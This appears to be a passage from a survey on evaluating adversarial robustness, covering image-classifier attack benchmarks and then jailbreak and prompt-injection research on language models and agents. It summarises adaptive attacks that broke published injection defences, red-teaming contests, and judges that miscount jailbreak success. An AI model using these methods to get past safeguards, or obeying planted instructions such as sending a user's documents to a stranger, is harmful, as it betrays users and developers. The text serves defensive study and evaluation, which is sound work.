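A leaderboard of defences depends on the quality of its attacks. AttackBench, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, ranks the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same limit on forward and backward passes for every attack.

AttackBench combines the results of all the attacks by keeping the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. This gives the lowest known curve of accuracy against ε, and an attack's optimality depends on how close its own curve comes to it. Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 90% and the combined attacks bring this to zero at ε = 0.1. An attack that found no errors up to that point would leave an area of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under its curve. If the combined attacks leave 0.04 and a single attack leaves 0.05, that attack's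 optimality is

(0.09 − 0.05) / (0.09 − 0.04) = 80%

An attack with a score of 100% has matched the best known result, though every attack in the collection may have missed closer errors.

Cinà and colleagues found large differences between programs that were supposed to implement the same attack, so the name of an attack in a paper is not enough to establish how strong the test was. On CIFAR-10, AutoPGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. In the example above, the area under the curve would be about 0.045 for the first and 0.077 for the second. That area equals the average distance to the nearest error found, so using the weaker program would make the network look about 70% more robust. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some programs also crashed or had bugs in how they handled labels.

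### Whole curves instead of one budget

Scionis and colleagues used the same measure to build an alternative to AutoAttack. They started with seven minimum-distance attacks, including a version of AutoPGD that they adapted, and ran each with different targets and random starting points where the attack allowed them. An algorithm then repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack most improved the combined result per query (one forward or backward pass). They built the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

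At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks for ℓ2 changes, on ten for ℓ1 and on five for ℓ∞. Its average gain for ℓ2 was 1.5 percentage points, but on one ImageNet network the gap was wider, with AutoAttack leaving 20.3% accuracy and the combination 15.5%. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average, although it used at most 6,691 queries per image on these networks and the combination could use 12,000. So for ℓ∞, the distance that matters most for the leaderboard, a strong competitor found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed.

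An advantage of the new method is that it measures the whole curve of accuracy against ε. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking as the budget varied. In the ℓ∞ ranking, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places. One of them led another by almost nine points at 4/255 but fell behind it at larger budgets.

Changing the distance measure can change the results even more. One CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes kept 66.5% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes but only 9.1% against ℓ1 changes of size 12. A network trained against ℓ1 changes kept 35.5% against ℓ∞ changes and 52.0% against ℓ1 changes. A user who expects attackers to alter a few pixels strongly could easily choose the wrong network from an ℓ∞ leaderboard.

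The combinations contain only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that they are unsuitable for defences that mask gradients. AutoAttack does include Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

### A defence that catches the attack

A fixed suite searches for a particular kind of failure, and a defence can make that failure harmless. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that gives every real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. During training, the network learns to label clean pictures of cats "cat" and attacked ones "dummy cat". In use, the system translates "dummy cat" back into "cat".

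AutoAttack tries to raise some other output above the correct one. Suppose a picture of a cat has a logit of 5 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog". The easiest way to meet the attack's objective is to raise "dummy cat", because the network has learned to respond to attacks that way. If the logits become 3, 6 and 2, the objective is met, but the system still answers "cat" because it counts "dummy cat" as "cat". To cause a wrong answer, the attack has to raise another real class, such as "dog", or that class's dummy above both "cat" and "dummy cat".

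DAWA lowers both at once. If z_c is the logit of the correct class and z_d that of its dummy, the attack gives the correct class a weight of

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(z_c − z_d)))

and the dummy a weight of 1 − α, where k is a positive constant. Most of the pressure therefore falls on whichever of the two is higher. In the picture with logits of 3 and 6, a k of 1 puts about 95% of the weight on the dummy.

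Yu and colleagues applied the attack, with a budget of 8/255, to three versions of the defence, each combined with a different form of adversarial training.

| Training combined with dummy classes | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | DAWA, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | DAWA, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.61% | 29.52% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency | 57.18% | 31.32% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

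On the first CIFAR-10 network, DAWA reduced accuracy more in three steps than the whole of AutoAttack did, so the gradients were evidently useful. The defence also appears to satisfy RobustBench's entry rules, since it uses neither random numbers nor an optimisation loop. Those rules exclude defences that make the search difficult, but here the search worked well and had the wrong objective. The attack on asymmetrical adversarial training had failed for much the same reason, because it rewarded changes that did not alter the system's answer.

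Under the better attack, the network that had seemed far more robust than Mądry and colleagues' scored about 15 points below theirs. The comparison is approximate because the networks have different architectures. Another attack may lower any of the six DAWA scores further.

### What a common suite can replace

A common suite is useful because many evaluations were poor without one. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for almost every model, without studying any of the defences. A developer who runs AutoAttack can no longer get a high score by choosing a bad step size, stopping after ten steps or returning the last point instead of the best. Readers can also compare two papers that used the same suite, the same test images and networks trained for the same perturbation budget, which was rarely possible before.

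Tramèr and colleagues hold that no fixed suite can replace an adaptive attack, and their hand-made attacks broke defences that AutoAttack had only partly defeated. Developers can also overfit to a public suite, even without cheating. Someone who tries twenty designs and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score will tend to select a design on which AutoAttack happens to fail. Croce and colleagues anticipated this overfitting, and it is their main reason for inviting adaptive attacks on the leaderboard's entries.

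The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the reliability of an AutoAttack score depends on the model. For an ordinary network with standard adversarial training, the score is probably close to the best that current attacks can achieve. Many researchers have attacked such networks, and Scionis and colleagues' combinations gained almost nothing on them in ℓ∞. Networks with an unusual output layer, detector or preprocessing step have not been tested as extensively. For either kind of network, a low score shows conclusively that the network is not robust, provided that the inputs the attack finds also cause errors in the complete system. A high score for a new mechanism mainly shows that it is worth designing an attack specifically for that defence.

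### Handing the adaptive attack to an AI agent

If a program could read a defence's code and design the attack, evaluators might be able to run adaptive tests with little effort. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language models can do this. An AI agent receives the description and code of a published defence and must produce altered images that stay within the budget and fool the defence. Scoring needs no human judgement, because a program can run the defence on the images and count the errors. An agent that did well would be immediately useful, because researchers do the same task by hand.

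The benchmark contains two kinds of defence. Some resemble homework exercises, with short, tidy code written so that a student can find the flaw. The others are the original code from research papers, which is often long and badly documented and may depend on outdated software. Carlini and colleagues' agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, it broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%).

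Both results come from language models available by early 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and the success rate on real defences may now be much higher. Researchers would still need to check an agent's failures carefully, because the agent may just have failed to get the code to run.

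## Language models: defences tested by algorithms and by people

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It reads its input, called the prompt, assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with making weapons, and attackers look for prompts that get past this training.

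### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a language model to produce content that its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else. Injections are most dangerous for agents, language models that can use tools to send emails, change files or book travel. A planted instruction might make an agent send its user's private documents to a stranger. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by whose intentions the attack defeats, the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

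### A definition without a ball

For image classifiers, the perturbation set contains only inputs close to the original, because larger changes could alter the correct label. Rando and colleagues explain that jailbreaks have no such natural limit. Instructions for building a bomb are forbidden whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreaker may submit any text at all. The worst case becomes

risk = E over goals q [ max over prompts p of P( s(R, q) = 1 ) ]

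Here q is a forbidden goal, R is the model's random response to the prompt p, and s is a criterion that equals 1 if the response achieves the goal. The average runs over goals instead of inputs, and the maximum runs over every text the model can accept. An attacker needs only one working prompt per goal, and anyone who learns that prompt can reuse it.

In prompt injection, the attacker controls only the planted text, while the user's request and the developer's instructions stay fixed. The threat model therefore restricts where the attacker can write, but puts almost no restriction on the content.

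Allowing any text also allows attacks that show nothing about a model's robustness. For example, a user can paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which produces a harmful output but gives the user nothing new. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

Text is also harder to search than images. PGD can make a pixel slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete, so a gradient only roughly indicates which token to try next. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known attack of this type, searches for a string of about 20 tokens to add to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ such strings. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one string.

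Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that automated attacks often fail on some requests even when the model has no added defence. An attack on an image classifier with no limit on the change should always succeed, so failure is a warning sign that the attack is weak. When an unlimited attack on a language model fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is robust or the search was weak. Certificates offer little help either, because a verifier needs a bounded set of inputs and a formal definition of an error.

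### Deciding whether an attack worked

A program can check whether an image attack succeeded by comparing two labels, but checking a jailbreak requires reading the model's answer, and most benchmarks leave this to another program, called the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success criterion from the judge, which is often a highly imperfect stand-in for it. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 10% of requests. If the judge misses a fifth of the successes and wrongly counts 15% of the failures as successes, it reports a success rate of 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 21.5%, and most of the successes it reports are actually failures.

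Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways. The simplest judge counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a larger language model that follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. It scores a refusal as 0 and rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The score is then (s + c − 2)/8, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success, so ratings of 4 and 3 succeed with 0.625.

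The table shows average success rates over the three models.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Automatic rephrasing (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

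Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers to the translation attack and found that in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English. The phrase-list judge counts such an answer as a success because it finds no refusal in it. Each of the other two judges counts some answers as successes that the other counts as failures, so neither is simply stricter. Without independent labels for the answers, the experiment can't show which of these two is more accurate.

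Even a better judge can produce misleading scores. Rando and colleagues warn that a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers. People are not a perfect standard either, since few can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

An attack that optimises its score may also exploit flaws in how that score is calculated. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker could choose the phrase that the model had to output. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it and earned a high score without showing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

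Agents are easier to score, because a program can check whether the email went out.

### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr and colleagues tested defences for language models much as Tramèr and colleagues had tested defences for image classifiers in 2020. They chose twelve recent defences of four kinds and attacked each with methods they expected to work against it. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

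| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text keeps the model on its intended task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | The model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden test reveals that an injection has taken effect | Data Sentinel, MELON |

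Prompt Sandwiching defends against prompt injection by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model still follows the request. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from an injection.

According to Nasr and colleagues, developers now usually test language model defences on a fixed set of known attacks, or with a general attack such as GCG, run with little computation and not adapted to the defence. For most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

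In the new tests, Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first, which they used only against RPO, follows gradients. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which makes whatever raises its score more likely in later attempts. The third is an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per case. The fourth kind is human. Like Athalye and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues gave a defence no credit for making attacks slow or computationally demanding.

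Against RPO, the gradient attack succeeded in 96% of cases and reinforcement learning in 98%. Reinforcement learning always succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ and always got past Data Sentinel. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% on a static test set to 96% under the search. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, it rose from as little as 1% to at least 95%.

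More detailed figures exist for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks while reading text that may contain injections. Nasr and colleagues used 80 pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. The first three columns of figures are for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last is for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Static attack | Search | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
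|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The static results depend heavily on the underlying model. Spotlighting's 1% came from combining it with MetaSecAlign, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro the same static attack succeeded in 28% of cases. GPT-5 Mini withstood the static attack every time even without a defence, so a developer who tested only that attack on it would have learned nothing about the defence. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases.

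PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but agents completed only 39% of their users' tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Such filters block a lot of harmless text, and it is unclear how much protection would remain at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The choice of 80 cases cannot explain so large a drop, although the search's results also vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

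Information about the defence made the search more successful against MELON. On another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information and in 95% with the paper and the code.

These figures cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because the benchmarks, attacks and underlying models differ. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides which tools to call before it reads any untrusted text. Injected instructions cannot change a plan that already exists, so most of the selected attacks would have failed against them. But such an agent cannot handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

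### What people found

Red-teaming is testing by people who try to make a system fail. Nasr and colleagues ran a public red-teaming contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants wrote text that an agent would find in its tool results, watched the agent respond and tried again. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful texts earned more points, which encouraged people to look for shorter ones after their first success.

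Participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants directly with the search on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one participant succeeded in each.

This compares one run of a program with several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search would probably succeed considerably more often if it were run several times from fresh starts. The result therefore shows that the search missed many weaknesses, but not that a typical person is better at finding them.

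The share of submissions that succeeded is an even poorer measure, because the people attempting each challenge differed in skill, persistence and the number of attempts they sent. On one model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it, though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that small static test sets are misleading and that model-based judges are unreliable. They also conclude that automated attacks are useful, but that surviving them does not establish robustness, and that human red-teaming still finds failures these attacks miss. For image classifiers, by contrast, PGD found adversarial examples far better than any person could.

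Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reported a similar failure earlier in 2025, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight agent defences they tested, with attack success rates above 50%.

### Attackers that learn from each attempt

The attacks in a static test set do not change when a model refuses them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark in which one language model attacks another over up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender starts each round afresh. In each of 21 scenarios, the defender has a task, such as handling support tickets, and the attacker controls part of the text it reads. A program checks the defender's output for a specific violation, such as revealing a secret code.

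Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five contests for every pairing and scenario, or 945 in all.

| Defender | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues reported 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds in their ICML abstract. The lower figures come from a later revision.

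The increase could occur even if the attackers learned nothing. If every round had an independent 1% chance of success, attackers would succeed in 14% of contests within 15 rounds. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without that information succeeded in none of 36, with the same limit of 15 attempts. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

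In another set of contests, however, letting the defender remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. A real attacker can often avoid this by opening a new session, and the benchmark's main rules represent that case.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks. The attacks worked in 67% of trials when sent again to the same model, but in only 12% when sent to the other models. Testing a model with attacks that broke a different one can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

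Results differed widely between scenarios, which the averages do not show. In 60 contests per defender, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a protected password 30 times, GPT-5.4 6 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3 times. In a scenario with forged reviews of a scientific paper, attackers fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Claude Opus 4.6 never. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that told the model to trust the original task over later additions eliminated the recorded successes in the forged-review scenario but had no effect in the password scenario. Jain and colleagues chose these two scenarios for larger tests after seeing the first results, and they warn against reading the averages as a general ranking. The attackers' success rate was still rising at round 15, so the figures depend on the number of rounds allowed.

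### Success over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model refuses a request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the model offers little protection against repeated attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this without an attack. They sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times in its original wording. With one answer per request, no judge had counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the language-model judge counted at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal manual reading found about 42%. The judge based on refusal phrases reported 100%, partly because Llama 2 sometimes produced incoherent text that contained no refusal.

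Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it would report a 63% success rate after 100 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

The number of attempts can reverse a comparison between attacks. On one model, rewriting the request succeeded for 64% of requests, and using a fictional scenario succeeded for 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed both attacks at most five answers per request, which gave the scenario more attempts and rewriting fewer. Rewriting then succeeded for 16% of requests and the scenario for 66%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

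The formula assumes the same p for every request, which is rarely true. Suppose the average p is 1% because one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. The success rate then stays at 1% however many times the attacker tries each request. Predicting the effect of more attempts requires knowing how p varies between requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this leads to a simple rule for the requests on which no attempt has yet succeeded:

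share unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small if many requests have a success probability close to zero. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. If every request had the same success probability, only 0.01% would remain, so ignoring the variation between requests would greatly overestimate the attacker's success.

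Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack's success rate after 1,000. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction. A simpler baseline was off by 12.04 points. The fit applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law in the number of attempts. Growth later becomes exponential, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the datasets. A finite set of requests always has a hardest one. Once the attacker has broken all the others, the chance that this one remains unbroken falls exponentially with further attempts, even if a larger set would still follow the power law. Extrapolating far beyond the number of attempts made is therefore risky.

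### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. They estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a forbidden output, even if it never does during testing, and study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

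They assume that minus the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it is 10 for 100 prompts and 7 for 1,000 (probabilities of about 0.005% and 0.09%), the factor is 0.7, so the forecast is 4.9 for 10,000 prompts and 3.43 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the forbidden output about 3% of the time. In practice, they fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so the forecast is sensitive to which prompts the set happens to include.

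Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two 2024 Claude models and their base models. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because checking full answers would have taken far more computation.

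*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to new prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 has a risk above some threshold, the chance that 1,000 new prompts include at least one such prompt is again 63%.

Both methods assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, or for attackers who keep drawing from the same source. An adaptive attacker changes the distribution after every refusal. Jones and colleagues limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. Such a forecast describes the risk from a given source of inputs, as probabilistic robustness does for images, but does not bound the worst case.

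### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that the problems studied in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those studied in image models. Their main evidence is that the possible inputs are unlimited, attacks are difficult to search for, and the judges that decide whether an attack succeeded make mistakes. They add that companies change their models without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat earlier experiments. It has also become harder to measure how much a defence reduces a model's usefulness, because a general-purpose model has no single accuracy figure that would show the loss.

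Schwinn and colleagues share much of this diagnosis and propose that researchers study narrow problems with clear outcomes, preferably on open models, and measure different harms separately. It is much easier to check whether a model outputs a slur than whether an answer is harmful. A developer could also train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a hidden trigger. An evaluator would then know that a successful input exists and could measure how often attacks find one, much as researchers could use the certified MNIST network to see how close AutoAttack came to the true worst-case accuracy. The trigger would need careful design, however, because Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors show that some triggers are infeasible for any attack to find.

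Both papers discuss the objection that real attackers do not keep to narrow problems, so researchers who study unlimited attackers are finally working on the right problem. Schwinn and colleagues concede that people working on real systems found some important weaknesses that automated attacks had missed, and they therefore present simple objectives as a complement to such work. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that attacks on real systems are worth publishing when the harm is clear, but that papers aiming at scientific understanding should choose formally defined problems.

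Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that outsiders would rarely re-evaluate defences for language models, because the tests require so many resources. Nasr and colleagues published such a re-evaluation later the same year, so the prediction was too pessimistic. But several of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have resources few universities can match.

Others argue that no single defence has to be robust if a system has several layers, such as filters on inputs and outputs and limits on suspicious accounts. Text filters can examine the meaning of a request and its answer, an advantage that image detectors lacked. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but an adaptive attacker can search for an input that passes both. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks worked even against several filters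 combined, though they still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

Blocking accounts instead limits the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 20% chance of getting the account blocked. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked only about 5% of the time, whereas with unlimited attempts success is almost certain. Blocking helps less if new accounts are cheap or if the attacker can practise on a similar system. Rando and colleagues' main concern about layered systems is that outsiders cannot test them properly when companies keep the layers secret.

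There is also evidence that newer models are harder to attack. The search's successful attacks took a median of 13 queries against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini, where it also failed in a quarter of cases. Rando and colleagues accept that average robustness may be improving but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Jain and colleagues' results fit that distinction, since attackers almost never succeeded in the first round but broke every model in some scenarios within 15 rounds.

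## Evaluation guidance and how to read a robustness claim

Many of the failed evaluations of image classifiers and language models had faults that a careful evaluator could have found before publication. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019), the main guide to testing a defence, lists the most common ones. Its nine authors include people who had built well-known defences and people who had broken them. They published it as a living document because they expected new mistakes to replace the old ones.

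### Principles

A defence needs a threat model precise enough for an experiment to refute its claim, and if the claim is about security, the threat model must also include a realistic attacker. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images rather than optimisation. High robust accuracy at 8/255 would be poor evidence that the detector could stop these attackers.

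Carlini and colleagues also want developers to distrust their own results. Someone who has spent months on a defence will easily take a failed attack as proof that the defence works. When an attack fails, the developer should try as hard as possible to break the defence.

An attack has to suit the defence it tests. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a forerunner of the 2019 guide, explained why with a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Anyone can read the message by moving the letters back 13 places. A cipher that moves them 14 places defeats that attack but is no safer, because the attacker only has to change one number. Carlini added that more than 200 papers had proposed defences by then, and that well over half of these defences already withstood existing attacks, so another defence that did the same was no advance.

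Finally, developers should release their code and the trained model they tested. When Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a single command that runs the complete defence on one input. Developers tend to write code that processes a whole test set quickly, but an outsider first needs a simple, correct version to check that an attack passes through every component.

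### The checklist

The guide's checklist has three tiers. A fault in the first tier can invalidate the whole claim. The second tier covers faults that may hide a weak defence but don't apply to every design, and the third covers special cases. The table lists a few checks from each tier.

| Tier | Check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws | Attack the complete defence | The attack bypassed a purifier or detector |
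| Severe flaws | Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero | The attack fails even when success is certain |
| Severe flaws | Report every setting of the attack | Too few steps, or steps that are too small |
| Common pitfalls | Use attacks that work in different ways | All the attacks fail for the same reason |
| Common pitfalls | Start the search from several random points | The result depends on a bad starting point |
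| Special cases | Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | Gradient attacks miss errors that guessing finds |
| Special cases | Remove parts of the defence and attack again | The apparent robustness comes from an unrelated part |
| Special cases | Run a new attack on a defence known to be weak | The new attack never works on anything |

Clean accuracy is in the first tier because a defence can do more harm than good. Suppose an ordinary model has 95% clean accuracy and fails on every attacked input, while a robust model has 87% clean accuracy and gets half of the attacked inputs right. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when more than about 14% of inputs are attacks. If an error on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the robust model is better once attacks exceed about 0.16% of inputs.

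Using many attacks adds little if they are nearly the same. The basic iterative method, for example, is PGD without the random start, so a paper that lists both has in effect run one test twice. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to many standard ones. They also advise against testing only with the attack used in training, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack.

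Removing components helps because a defence often includes changes that aren't meant to provide robustness, such as an extra layer that keeps training stable. The evaluator removes only the parts meant to provide robustness, then attacks the remaining model. If it still seems robust, the other changes are probably interfering with the attack.

Some developers claim that a method improves robustness in general, not only against one kind of change. For images, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing such claims with small rotations and shifts, corruptions common in practice, and increasing amounts of random noise. An evaluator can try the rotations one by one, so gradient masking can't hide the errors. These tests lose their value as a check on general robustness if developers train on them.

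If an earlier defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, a new defence should be compared with the 80% figure. Carlini's 2018 advice describes a worse mistake, which he called the most common comparison in the literature. A paper reports 90% accuracy for its own defence under fixed attacks and compares this with the 10% that an older defence kept under an adaptive attack. The 80-point difference depends on the strength of the attacks as well as the quality of the defences, so the newer defence may be no better.

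Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to use the list as a pass mark, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, had not satisfied every one. They included each item because it would have exposed a fault in several real evaluations. A missing item is therefore a reason to ask why, though the check may not make sense for that defence.

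### Counting image by image

When an evaluator runs several attacks, the score depends on how they combine the results. Suppose a model classifies 100 test images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on a different 30 of them. Scoring each attack separately and reporting the lower accuracy gives 70%. But an adversary who can choose the attack for each image fools the model on 60 of them, so the accuracy is 40%.

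The checklist gives the formula for the lower figure:

per-example accuracy = mean over inputs x of [ min over attacks a of f(a(x)) ]

Here a(x) is the altered input that attack a produces from x, and f is 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 if not. The minimum is 0 if any attack succeeds. Taking the mean before the minimum gives the 70%, because the adversary must then use the same attack on every image. The per-example figure is never higher than that.

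Carlini and colleagues report that the two figures are often very close in practice. In Croce and Hein's tests of AutoAttack, they were close for some networks but not for others, and a reader can't tell from the separate scores which case applies.

Per-example results can also show which of two defences is more robust when separate scores for each attack cannot. Suppose defence A keeps 80% accuracy under one attack and 50% under another, while defence B keeps 60% and 65%. The share of examples classified correctly under both attacks could be anywhere from 30% to 50% for A and from 25% to 60% for B, depending on how far the errors overlap, so either defence might be more robust. Combining the results this way is meaningful only if both attacks fall under the same threat model.

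### False alarms

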